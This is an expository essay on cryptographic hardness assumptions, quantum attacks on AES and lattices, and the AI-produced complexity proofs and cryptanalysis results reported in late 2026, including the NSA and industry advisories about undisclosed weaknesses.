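A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm could reduce the number of guesses from *N* to about the square root of *N*. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, Valsorda explains why it is misleading to conclude, as people often do, that this makes a 128-bit key only as strong as a 64-bit one.

Splitting an ordinary key search equally among 65,536 computers makes it 65,536 times faster. Grover's algorithm gains less because it has to make its tries one after another, and the number of tries grows with the square root of the number of keys. Splitting the keys among 65,536 quantum computers therefore makes the search only 256 times faster, and Christof Zalka proved in 1997 that no other way of sharing the work is better.

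Valsorda assumes fast, error-free quantum computers that perform one basic operation every microsecond, and an AES circuit that takes 232 such operations in a row. A full search needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ tries, which would take a single machine about 100 million years. Finishing in ten years would require about 140 trillion machines running continuously without a fault. By the same arithmetic, a 256-bit key would require more machines than the Earth has atoms.

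Better circuits could lower these numbers, but probably not by much. Valsorda notes that the circuit contributes only 17 bits to a total computation of about 2¹⁰⁴·⁵, and that ten years of improvements since the earliest estimate have saved 7.5 bits. Elliptic curves, a widely used basis for public-key encryption, are much more vulnerable to quantum attack. Valsorda estimates that breaking AES-128 with Grover's algorithm would take about 4 × 10²³ times as much computation as breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key with Shor's.

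The US standards agency, NIST, thinks it quite likely that Grover's algorithm will give little or no advantage against AES. It uses AES-128 as the benchmark for the lowest of its five strength categories for post-quantum schemes. Germany's information security office still recommends 128-bit keys for new systems. NIST's view is conditional on nobody discovering a new weakness in AES, and so is all the arithmetic about guessing, energy and quantum search.

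### Three levels of assurance

How likely such a weakness is depends on the type of cipher:

| Level | Examples | Reason for confidence | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | One-time pad | A theorem | Users reuse the key, lose it or fail to make it random |
| Long-tested, with little structure | AES, SHA-3, BLAKE3 | Years of failed attacks on many different designs | Somebody finds an unexpected shortcut |
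| Resting on algebraic structure | RSA, elliptic curves, lattices | Years of failed attacks on a few problems | Somebody finds a shortcut in the structure, or builds a large quantum computer (for RSA and elliptic curves) |

At the proved level, Shannon's theorem about the one-time pad holds however intelligent the attacker is. Quantum key distribution, which creates a shared key by sending easily disturbed quantum signals, doesn't need a hardness assumption either. But the one-time pad needs enormous keys and quantum key distribution needs special equipment, so almost all everyday encryption belongs to the other two levels.

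Symmetric ciphers and hash functions have no such proof, but there are many of them. Barak writes that "you can't throw a rock without hitting a one-way function". Besides the ciphers in use, candidate one-way functions include those based on groups of mutual friends planted in a random network, random satisfiability formulas, and long random sequences of operations that each affect three bits. A shortcut for one wouldn't necessarily help with the others.

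AES has been a standard since 2001, and Green points out that the NSA has also tested it extensively in private. Practitioners apply a strict standard, calling a cipher weak if any attack is faster than trying every key, and for many "broken" designs the best known attack still takes exponential time. But long-tested functions do sometimes fail in practice. The hash function SHA-1 was a standard for years before researchers produced two different files with the same fingerprint, which a hash function is supposed to prevent.

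Aumasson is confident that large language models (LLMs) won't break any established scheme. He argues that nearly all attacks on symmetric ciphers use the same idea of looking for statistical traces that a change in the input leaves in the output. People have explored that idea so thoroughly that he doesn't expect AI to find an entirely new kind of attack. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people had also explored the Riemann hypothesis thoroughly before AI proved it. His point about structure is stronger, because the designers of BLAKE3 tried to leave a solver nothing to work with like the theory that surrounds the Riemann hypothesis. Green is more cautious. He thinks AI may eventually make real progress against symmetric ciphers with new techniques, and hopes it will also help people design stronger ciphers.

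### Why public-key encryption needs structure

Public-key encryption needs structure, because the receiver has to be able to undo scrambling that everyone else finds irreversible. The method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976 uses structure to let two strangers, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens.

Alice and Bob publicly choose the numbers 5 and 23, and agree to keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Alice secretly picks 6 and announces the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 15 and announces the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Alice then raises Bob's 19 to the power of 6, Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power of 15, and both get a remainder of 2, because (5¹⁵)⁶ and (5⁶)¹⁵ are the same number. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19, but needs one of the secret powers to calculate the 2. Finding that power is called the discrete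 logarithm problem. It is trivial with numbers this small, but no known method for ordinary computers is fast enough when the numbers are well chosen and hundreds of digits long.

Alice and Bob can reach the same secret only because raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order. If they encrypted the number with two AES keys instead, the order would matter and they would get different results.

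Ralph Merkle had already found a method that needs no such rule, only a one-way function. In the version Barak describes, the function has *N* possible inputs. Alice picks about √*N* of them at random and publishes their outputs. Bob tries random inputs until one gives an output on her list, which also takes about √*N* tries, and tells her which output it was. They now share an input, which an eavesdropper would need about *N* tries to find.

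With *N* = 10¹⁸, Alice and Bob each do about a billion steps, which takes one second on a computer that does a billion steps a second. The same computer would need about 32 years to find their secret, but the machine that makes 10¹⁸ guesses a second would need only one second. Alice and Bob's advantage grows as everyone's computers improve, but their work must still grow with the square root of the attacker's power, whereas users of AES need only add a few bits to the key.

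Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that this approach has a limit. If Alice and Bob can only compute the one-way function, without using its inner workings, an eavesdropper needs at most polynomially more steps than they do. Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody lowered the bound in 2009 to roughly the square of Alice and Bob's number of steps, so Merkle's scheme is essentially the best of its kind. According to lecture notes in MIT's *open questions*, a method that used the function's inner workings might do better, but it would need new ideas. Nobody knows a good way to do public-key encryption without algebraic structure, though nobody has proved that the structure is necessary.

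### Why structure leaves room for discovery

An attacker can also exploit the tidy rules that help the users. In the small example, the remainders of the powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps, and Shor's quantum algorithm works by finding such repetition. Ordinary computers can use some of this structure too, which is why RSA keys must be longer than AES keys. In the 2010s, mathematicians found methods that solve discrete logarithms in one family of number systems in only slightly more than polynomial time.

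In a typical lattice scheme, the receiver has a list of secret numbers and publishes many equations about them, each slightly wrong on purpose. Anyone could solve exact equations with school algebra, but using it on inexact ones makes the errors grow until they swamp the answer. Suppose the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 1,000. To send a 0, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations. To send a 1, the sender does the same and then adds 500 to the total. A sum of nearly correct equations is still nearly correct, so the receiver can put the secret numbers into the combined equation and see whether it is off by a little or by about 500.

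In 2017, Barak counted only two well-studied families of public-key schemes, one based on factoring and discrete logarithms and the other on lattices and error-correcting codes. To show how thin the evidence for public-key encryption is, he imagines that a mathematician called Dieter Chor had found fast methods for factoring and discrete logarithms in December 1977. Researchers would then probably have decided that public-key encryption had always been too good to be true. Shor's real method differs only in that it came in 1994 and needs a quantum computer.

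The factoring and lattice problems that ciphers rely on are also probably not NP-complete. A number's full list of prime factors quickly proves whether it has a prime factor below 1,000, whether the answer is yes or no. Nobody knows how to give short proofs of "no" for NP-complete problems, and most theorists think it is impossible. An AI could therefore find a fast factoring method without getting any closer to solving NP-complete problems. Adams's article for Pebblebed illustrates hardness with three NP-complete problems, but the evidence that those are hard doesn't apply to factoring or lattice problems.

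Defending a structured scheme can also require much more computation. AES users can square the attacker's work by doubling the key length. RSA users would need a key five or six times as long, because the best factoring methods slow down less as keys grow. Each use of the private key would then take over a hundred times as much work. Barak warns that even a moderate advance against lattices could force people to square the size of their keys. Going from a thousand bits to a million would be only a polynomial change, but it might make exchanging keys so expensive that smaller companies had to route their messages through a few large corporations or governments.

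Green thinks too few people have studied even the older public-key problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain, and he sees "a lot of fertile ground" for AI. The first results fit this view. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), an AI system found a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme, which cut its effective key length roughly in half. The project also improved attacks on seven-round AES but found nothing against the full ten rounds. Further lattice results followed in November. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of the four papers support the security of lattice-based schemes.

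Relying too heavily on this pattern would be a mistake. In early December 2026, the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. A day later, a British official confirmed that such a discovery was real and separate from the lattice work, but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The public therefore doesn't know whether the affected systems depend on algebraic structure or are symmetric ciphers or hash functions, which most cryptographers trust more.

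## What the AI proofs of 2026 changed about known limits

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several old questions about which problems are hard. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, many of them in theoretical computer science. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, wrote that if the proofs held up, his field had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades, although the AI had failed on more than 90% of the problems OpenAI gave it. More results followed over the next seven weeks, some showing that a problem is easier than nearly everyone had believed and others proving limits that apply even to a far more capable AI.

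### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 3-SAT, the standard version of satisfiability, each clause mentions three variables. Trying every combination of values for *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.69*n*). Later methods that make random choices reduced the 0.69 in the exponent to below 0.4.

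In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some fixed *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the worst inputs with *n* variables. If it is true, better algorithms can't keep lowering *c* towards zero. A stronger version, SETH, states that as the formulas' clauses get longer, *c* approaches 1, so that in the worst case no algorithm does much better than trying every assignment.

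On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that ETH is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens (word fragments). OpenAI's model found one the same day. Both papers give a running time of 2 to the power of

O(*n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*)),

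where the O stands for a constant multiplier that the formula leaves out. The number in front of *n* is no longer fixed, and it shrinks towards zero as formulas get larger. It shrinks extremely slowly, though. If the constant were 1, and we take logarithms to base 2, it would go like this:

| Variables in the formula | log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*) |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1 (no better than trying everything) |
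| 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) | 0.5 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) | 0.31 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 0.06 |

The actual algorithm starts to help much later than this. Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to work out the formula size at which it stops being plain exhaustive search. The simpler version in the main text searches exhaustively on every formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. An improved version in an appendix still does so on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has about 39,500 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes brute force somewhat earlier, at more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables by the company's own analysis.

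ETH was a claim about running time as formulas grow without limit, so an algorithm can refute it even if it is faster than exponential-time algorithms only on enormous formulas. People who use SAT solvers will notice no difference. Some people hoped to adapt the algorithm for practical use, but Fortnow predicted on the Computational Complexity blog that it will never beat clause learning.

### Results that lost their premise

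Theorists noticed the difference immediately because they had used ETH to show that many other problems are hard. Such a proof shows that if ETH holds, no algorithm can solve the problem faster than a certain speed. Novaknown reports in *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) that, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger.

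One of these results was that, if ETH were true, no algorithm for the Facebook request of finding *k* mutual friends could do fundamentally better, as *k* grows, than trying all groups of *k*. SETH similarly implied that no algorithm could count the edits separating two texts of *n* letters in much fewer than *n*² steps. These theorems are still valid, but their premises are now known to be false, so they establish nothing about these problems. Their conclusions could still be true, as Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity, and the refutation doesn't give anyone a faster way to find 300 mutual friends.

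Fortnow adds that the algorithm doesn't help with the travelling-salesman problem or with Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a target. To get faster-than-exponential methods for all of NP this way, someone would have to solve 3-SAT in time 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than √*n*, the cube root of *n*, and every other fixed root, and the new algorithm is far from that.

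Two more assumptions turned out to be false in the same month. The first concerned 3SUM, the problem of whether any three of *n* given whole numbers add up to zero. An easy method takes about *n*² steps, and most theorists believed that no method could lower the exponent. The second concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places, where the exponent seemed stuck at 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) presents algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. If we ignore constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm saves less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the algorithm halved the work.

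Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, had drafted a post two years earlier explaining why he believed all three assumptions. He published it in November as part of Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). In the draft, he was already less sure of them than of P ≠ NP. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP, which he finds hard to believe. By contrast, only 15 to 20 problems are known to have fast algorithms if and only if 3SUM does.

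The three assumptions were also much more precise than P ≠ NP. Lowering an exponent by 0.0008 was enough to refute one of them, whereas P ≠ NP could still be true even if an algorithm solved 3-SAT in 2^√*n* steps. Gasarch now suggests weaker replacements, such as an exponent of 1.5 for 3SUM, "at least until AI gives" a better algorithm.

### Unique games

Suppose each house in a town must be painted one of 1,000 colours. Every rule links two houses, and the colour of either one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, you can easily find it by picking a colour for one house, following the rules from house to house, and starting again with another colour if you reach a contradiction. This takes at most 1,000 attempts for each group of houses connected by rules.

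If the best colouring obeys only 99% of the rules, this method soon fails, because you don't know which rules to ignore. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to distinguish a town where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one where no colouring obeys more than 1%. This is the Unique Games Conjecture, and OpenAI's October release included a proof of it.

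Khot's conjecture implies limits on how well efficient methods can approximate the best answer. Say you want to divide people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, as is improving on the known guarantees for a large family of similar problems. So unless P = NP, no AI will find an efficient method that guarantees 88%. A good solver may still get much closer to the best division in cases that arise in practice, as solvers do with delivery routes.

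Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes how his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, reacted to the proof. She had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her, and had expected a proof to rest on one of a few known mathematical codes. OpenAI's model invented a new one, which she called "some alien craziness". She had always believed the conjecture, though many of her colleagues had not.

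In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow called SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture quite strong assumptions that nobody could be completely sure of, but that nobody was likely to disprove soon. In 2026, AI refuted one and proved the other within three weeks.

The October release also included a proof of a limit that doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. OpenAI's model showed that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every equation built from additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in whole numbers or fractions. For example, *x*² + *y*² = 2 has one (*x* = *y* = 1), but *x*² + *y*² = 3 has none. The problem is undecidable, like the halting problem, however capable the solver is.

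A month later, AI proved a conjecture about quantum computers that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the result rules out enormous quantum speed-ups for answering a yes-or-no question about a huge collection of random bits. Most experts hadn't expected such speed-ups to exist. The result doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, which exploits a pattern that random bits lack.

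### The permanent and the determinant

On 23 November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. Theorists had regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, when Leslie Valiant proposed it.

The permanent and the determinant are two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. The permanent is the sum of all the products that can be made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products are subtracted. For the table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*.

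A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that reduces the determinant to a few thousand steps, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and a 1 means that a worker can do a job, the permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job. Finding one such assignment is easy, but Valiant showed that counting them all is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

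VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that one can calculate with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. It contains the determinant. VNP is a larger class that contains the permanent. The new theorem shows that the permanent isn't in VP, so no method that only adds and multiplies can calculate it in polynomially many steps. The one exception is arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, where adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant.

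The two companies proved different lower bounds on the number of steps. Anthropic's is 2 to the power of (log *n*)^(4/3), and OpenAI's is 2 to the power of (log *n*)^(5/4), again leaving out constants. Anthropic's bound is the same as *n* raised to the cube root of log *n*, and OpenAI's is *n* raised to the fourth root. The power itself keeps growing, so both bounds eventually exceed *n*², *n*¹⁰ and every other polynomial:

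| Rows in the table | Anthropic's bound | OpenAI's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | *n*^2.2 | *n*^1.8 |
| 2⁶⁴ | *n*⁴ | *n*^2.8 |
| 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | *n*¹⁶ | *n*⁸ |

These are weak guarantees at any realistic size. With the constants set to 1, Anthropic's theorem shows that a table of 1,000 rows needs at least about three million steps, which a computer can do in a few milliseconds. The best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The true minimum could be anywhere between the two, and most theorists would guess it is near the high end.

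Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why the theorem doesn't bring P ≠ NP within reach. A method that only adds and multiplies can't look at the individual bits of a number and decide what to do next, as an ordinary computer can, so it could be much weaker. For instance, you can test whether an algebraic calculation always gives zero by putting in random numbers, but testing whether a logical formula is always false is as hard as SAT.

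### Matrix multiplication

AI broke the record for multiplying two square tables of numbers (matrices) and proved a limit on further improvement. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps for two *n* × *n* matrices, and decades of work had reduced the exponent to 2.37117 by August 2026. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25. In late November, OpenAI proved that any method using only the four basic operations of arithmetic needs at least *n*^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, so no such method can lower the exponent further.

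Unlike the bounds for the permanent, this one has no hidden constant, so it gives a definite minimum at sizes people use. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows each takes at least 500 million multiplications or divisions. No future AI can get below that without a different kind of method, such as one that manipulates individual bits. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch notes that the exponent could still be 2.

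In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the proof surprised him more than the answer did. He had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

### What Aaronson and Fortnow now expect

Before October, Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 97%. He lowered it to 95% after the refutation of ETH, and when a colleague asked about VP ≠ VNP, he said he was back up to 96%.

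These are small changes. Going from 97% to 95% lowers the odds that P ≠ NP from about 32 to 1 to 19 to 1. By Bayes's rule, that fits evidence 1.7 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. The move back to 96% fits evidence only about 1.3 times as likely if P ≠ NP as if P = NP. Aaronson was probably giving round numbers in conversation, but judging by them, neither theorem is strong evidence about P versus NP. He is much less certain about when a proof might arrive, and wouldn't rule out one the following week.

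Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm. In December he gave neural networks as an example on the blog Computational Complexity. Nobody really understands why they work as well as they do, yet a proof would have to show that no efficient network, whatever its settings, can find large groups of mutual friends. He sees no good way to do this.

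The reader who brought up the Kepler conjecture also argued that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months or even days. If so, Fortnow is in effect predicting that people working without AI would fail for centuries, and it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence.

The November results make Fortnow's position harder to defend. The theorems about the permanent and about matrix multiplication each rule out an infinite range of methods, including ones nobody has thought of. They apply only to restricted kinds of computation, and Fortnow is right that the step to all computation may be enormous. But Aaronson had thought one of these theorems might be nearly as hard to prove as P ≠ NP, and AI proved it seven weeks after finding the matching algorithm. Experts currently seem to be poor judges of how far away a proof is.

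### What a proof would mean for ciphers

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that any cipher is secure, because ciphers need problems that are hard on typical inputs and at the key sizes people use. Anthropic's bound for the permanent shows how little a proof can guarantee at those key sizes. Suppose a similar bound were proved for finding the key of a typical cipher, which is far more than a proof of P ≠ NP requires. For a 128-bit key, log *n* is 7, and 2 to the power of 7^(4/3) is about 11,000. A codebreaker would then need at least 11,000 steps, which take about a hundred-thousandth of a second on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

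The refutation of ETH, in turn, shows how a breakthrough in the other direction could leave every cipher intact. It even contradicts part of a 1955 conjecture by John Nash, who thought the work of finding the key would grow exponentially with the key's length for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers. Fortnow passes on an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that if a simple model of a computer can check an answer in *T* steps, it can find one in fewer than exponentially many steps in *T*. The work therefore can't grow exponentially for any cipher that scrambles a message in a number of steps proportional to the key length. For ciphers that take much longer to compute, the observation doesn't guarantee anything faster than trying every key. The algorithm behind it is an exhaustive search at every realistic size, so it has no effect on any cipher in use.

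A proof that P = NP could be just as harmless. If P = NP, people have had a polynomial-time method for finding keys since 1973, and it has never broken a cipher. That year Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs all possible programs at once, gives shorter ones a larger share of the time, and checks their outputs. If P = NP, one of those programs finds keys in polynomial time, and so does Levin's procedure. But a program's share of the time halves with every bit of its length, so if the key-finding program were 1,000 bits long, Levin's procedure would be about 10³⁰¹ times slower than the program itself.

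Fortnow would welcome a proof that came with a fast algorithm, since he thinks the benefits, such as cures for diseases, would outweigh the loss of cryptography. Gasarch replied that civilization would first have to get through the period when all the codes were broken, and he doubts that it would.

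## What AI has done to cryptography so far

In early December 2026, Gasarch's worry was still hypothetical because nobody had published a practical way to break any current encryption standard. But AI had weakened HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, and found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two new standards. AI companies had also told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on, but nobody involved would name the affected systems.

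### The RSA rumours

Rumours that an AI company had broken RSA circulated on X from October, with no named source. On 25 November Aaronson brought them to a much larger audience when he wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies had one or more undisclosed "bombshells" about breaking cryptosystems in current use. He was much less confident about what the bombshells were, and according to America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a web page that tracks the evidence, he hadn't seen the work. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) gives the version that spread, in which OpenAI, Anthropic or both could factor large numbers in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

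Aaronson noticed that OpenAI's large October release covered many areas of theoretical computer science but contained no cryptography. He also heard that AI companies were quietly checking whether their internal models could break important ciphers. Neither observation is specific to factoring.

Two days later he narrowed his claim. He said he had specific information about one coming breakthrough, which "will not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems", but nothing specific about more dangerous ones. Both posts hold up fairly well. Anthropic's lattice papers came out three days after the second post and match its description, and the weaknesses that the US government announced on 2 December concern cryptography in use. But neither the papers nor the announcement showed that anyone could factor large numbers quickly.

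On the day of Aaronson's first post, Google Research published six papers by AI agents on factoring and discrete logarithms, and some people mistook them for the rumoured break. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, replied that the papers "didn't break anything" and thought they were probably the source of the rumour. They can't be the whole explanation, since the rumour was several weeks older than the papers.

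The factoring paper is about the number field sieve, the fastest published method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers. People choose RSA key lengths by estimating how long the sieve would take. Mathematicians already had a formula for its running time, but they had derived it by assuming that certain numbers produced along the way behave like random ones. Google's agents proved the running time without unproved assumptions. The proof doesn't make the sieve faster, so the recommended key lengths stay the same. It also doesn't rule out a faster method.

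The discrete-logarithm paper covers only the family of number systems for which mathematicians found fast methods in the 2010s. Cryptographers had stopped considering that family for practical use long before. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis hasn't made factoring faster either. Theorems about how the primes are distributed have mainly helped people prove how fast existing methods run.

The factorization of a 270-digit number came from coordinating many computers, not from a faster method. The number is about 900 bits long, and by the sieve's formula, factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take roughly 30 billion times as much work. Good coordination can put more machines on the job and waste less of their time, but it can't make up a factor of 30 billion.

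The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) and the America 2.0 page both reported in late November that neither company had confirmed or published a fast factoring algorithm. By early December nobody had published one or shown they could break an RSA key of the size people use.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

NIST released its first post-quantum standards in 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. Another, ML-DSA, produces digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message or issued a software update. Both rely on structured lattices. In an unstructured scheme, the receiver independently picks every number that multiplies a secret in the published equations. In a structured scheme, a rule generates many of these numbers from a few starting ones. This makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but it also gives an attacker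 a pattern to exploit.

On 16 November Anthropic sent several outside cryptographers results that an internal Claude model had found about both kinds of lattice. Two weeks later it published them in four papers, with machine-checked proofs. One paper contains a new quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice schemes.

The new attack runs in quasi-polynomial time: the number of steps grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*), where the exponent rises very slowly with *n*. With logarithms to base 2, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies *n*^(log *n*) by about 130,000 and 2ⁿ by about 10⁷⁷. Cryptographers had believed that the number of steps needed to solve the problems behind the standards grew much more like 2ⁿ, so this is a big theoretical advance.

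The result doesn't make the standards any easier to break at present. The experts who received the results published their assessment as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 members, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far beyond anyone's reach. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the result has little immediate relevance because using it would require a quantum computer larger than the universe.

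The number of steps in an attack can grow slowly with *n* and still be astronomical, because the formula *n*^(log *n*) leaves out a constant that multiplies the exponent. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, *n* is 256. If the constant were 1, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps, few enough to be alarming. If it were 16, the attack would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. The larger, stronger versions of both standards also keep *n* at 256 and use more blocks of that size, so CIRG's point about slow growth applies to hypothetical schemes that scale differently.

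CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future. Matching the older attacks would mean reducing the number of steps by a factor of more than 2⁸⁰⁰. Because the constant is in the exponent, halving it reduces the number of steps to its square root, so three halvings would turn 2¹⁰⁰⁰ into 2¹²⁵. It is an open question whether any such improvement exists, and the size of the present gap doesn't settle it.

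Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counts these failures, along with the three supporting papers, as meaningful evidence that unstructured schemes are secure. A failed search is stronger evidence when more effort went into it, so CIRG wants AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each.

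CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. Other researchers had built these on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The attacks take only slightly less than exponential time.

### Advice on the new standards

NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic said that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are among the strongest public-key algorithms available, but that the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. These positions are compatible, since a scheme can be safe to adopt today and still be less likely to last fifty years than people thought before the results.

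CIRG recommends that organizations keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old public-key systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It advises them to choose the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker must break both, and systems in which engineers can replace a scheme quickly. It wants NIST and other standards bodies to approve more public-key schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

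### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA urged owners, operators and suppliers of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said jointly that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

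The agencies didn't name the companies or the algorithms. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Ryan Hurst (2026), who has worked on several such migrations, pointed out that they also didn't explain how much weaker the algorithms had become or what an attack would cost. At first it wasn't clear that the warning concerned anything new. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) noted that it might have referred to Anthropic's lattice research, although the NSA wrote "companies" in the plural and left its advice on lattice standards unchanged.

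Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cleared this up the next day, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. Martin reports that the agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

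The phrase "immediate and widespread threat" is less reassuring than it sounds. A threat can be immediate without being widespread, for example if an attack works now but only a rich government can afford it. The cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda considered this reading plausible in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). A threat can also be real but a few years away. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and described the move as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

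On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a slightly more definite joint statement. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the government. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public", which doesn't rule out a threat to a few valuable targets. They also confirmed that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

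OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". So the affected systems were never as strong as people believed, and AI revealed it. We would expect this if a hardness assumption were false or too optimistic. We can't tell which, because nobody has revealed whether the discoveries weaken the affected standards a little or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

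The discoveries are very probably about public-key systems, which cryptographers already trusted less than AES. The companies' remedy is to switch to post-quantum standards, which "rely on different math principles". Those standards replace public-key encryption and signatures, so switching to them would not help if AES had become weak.

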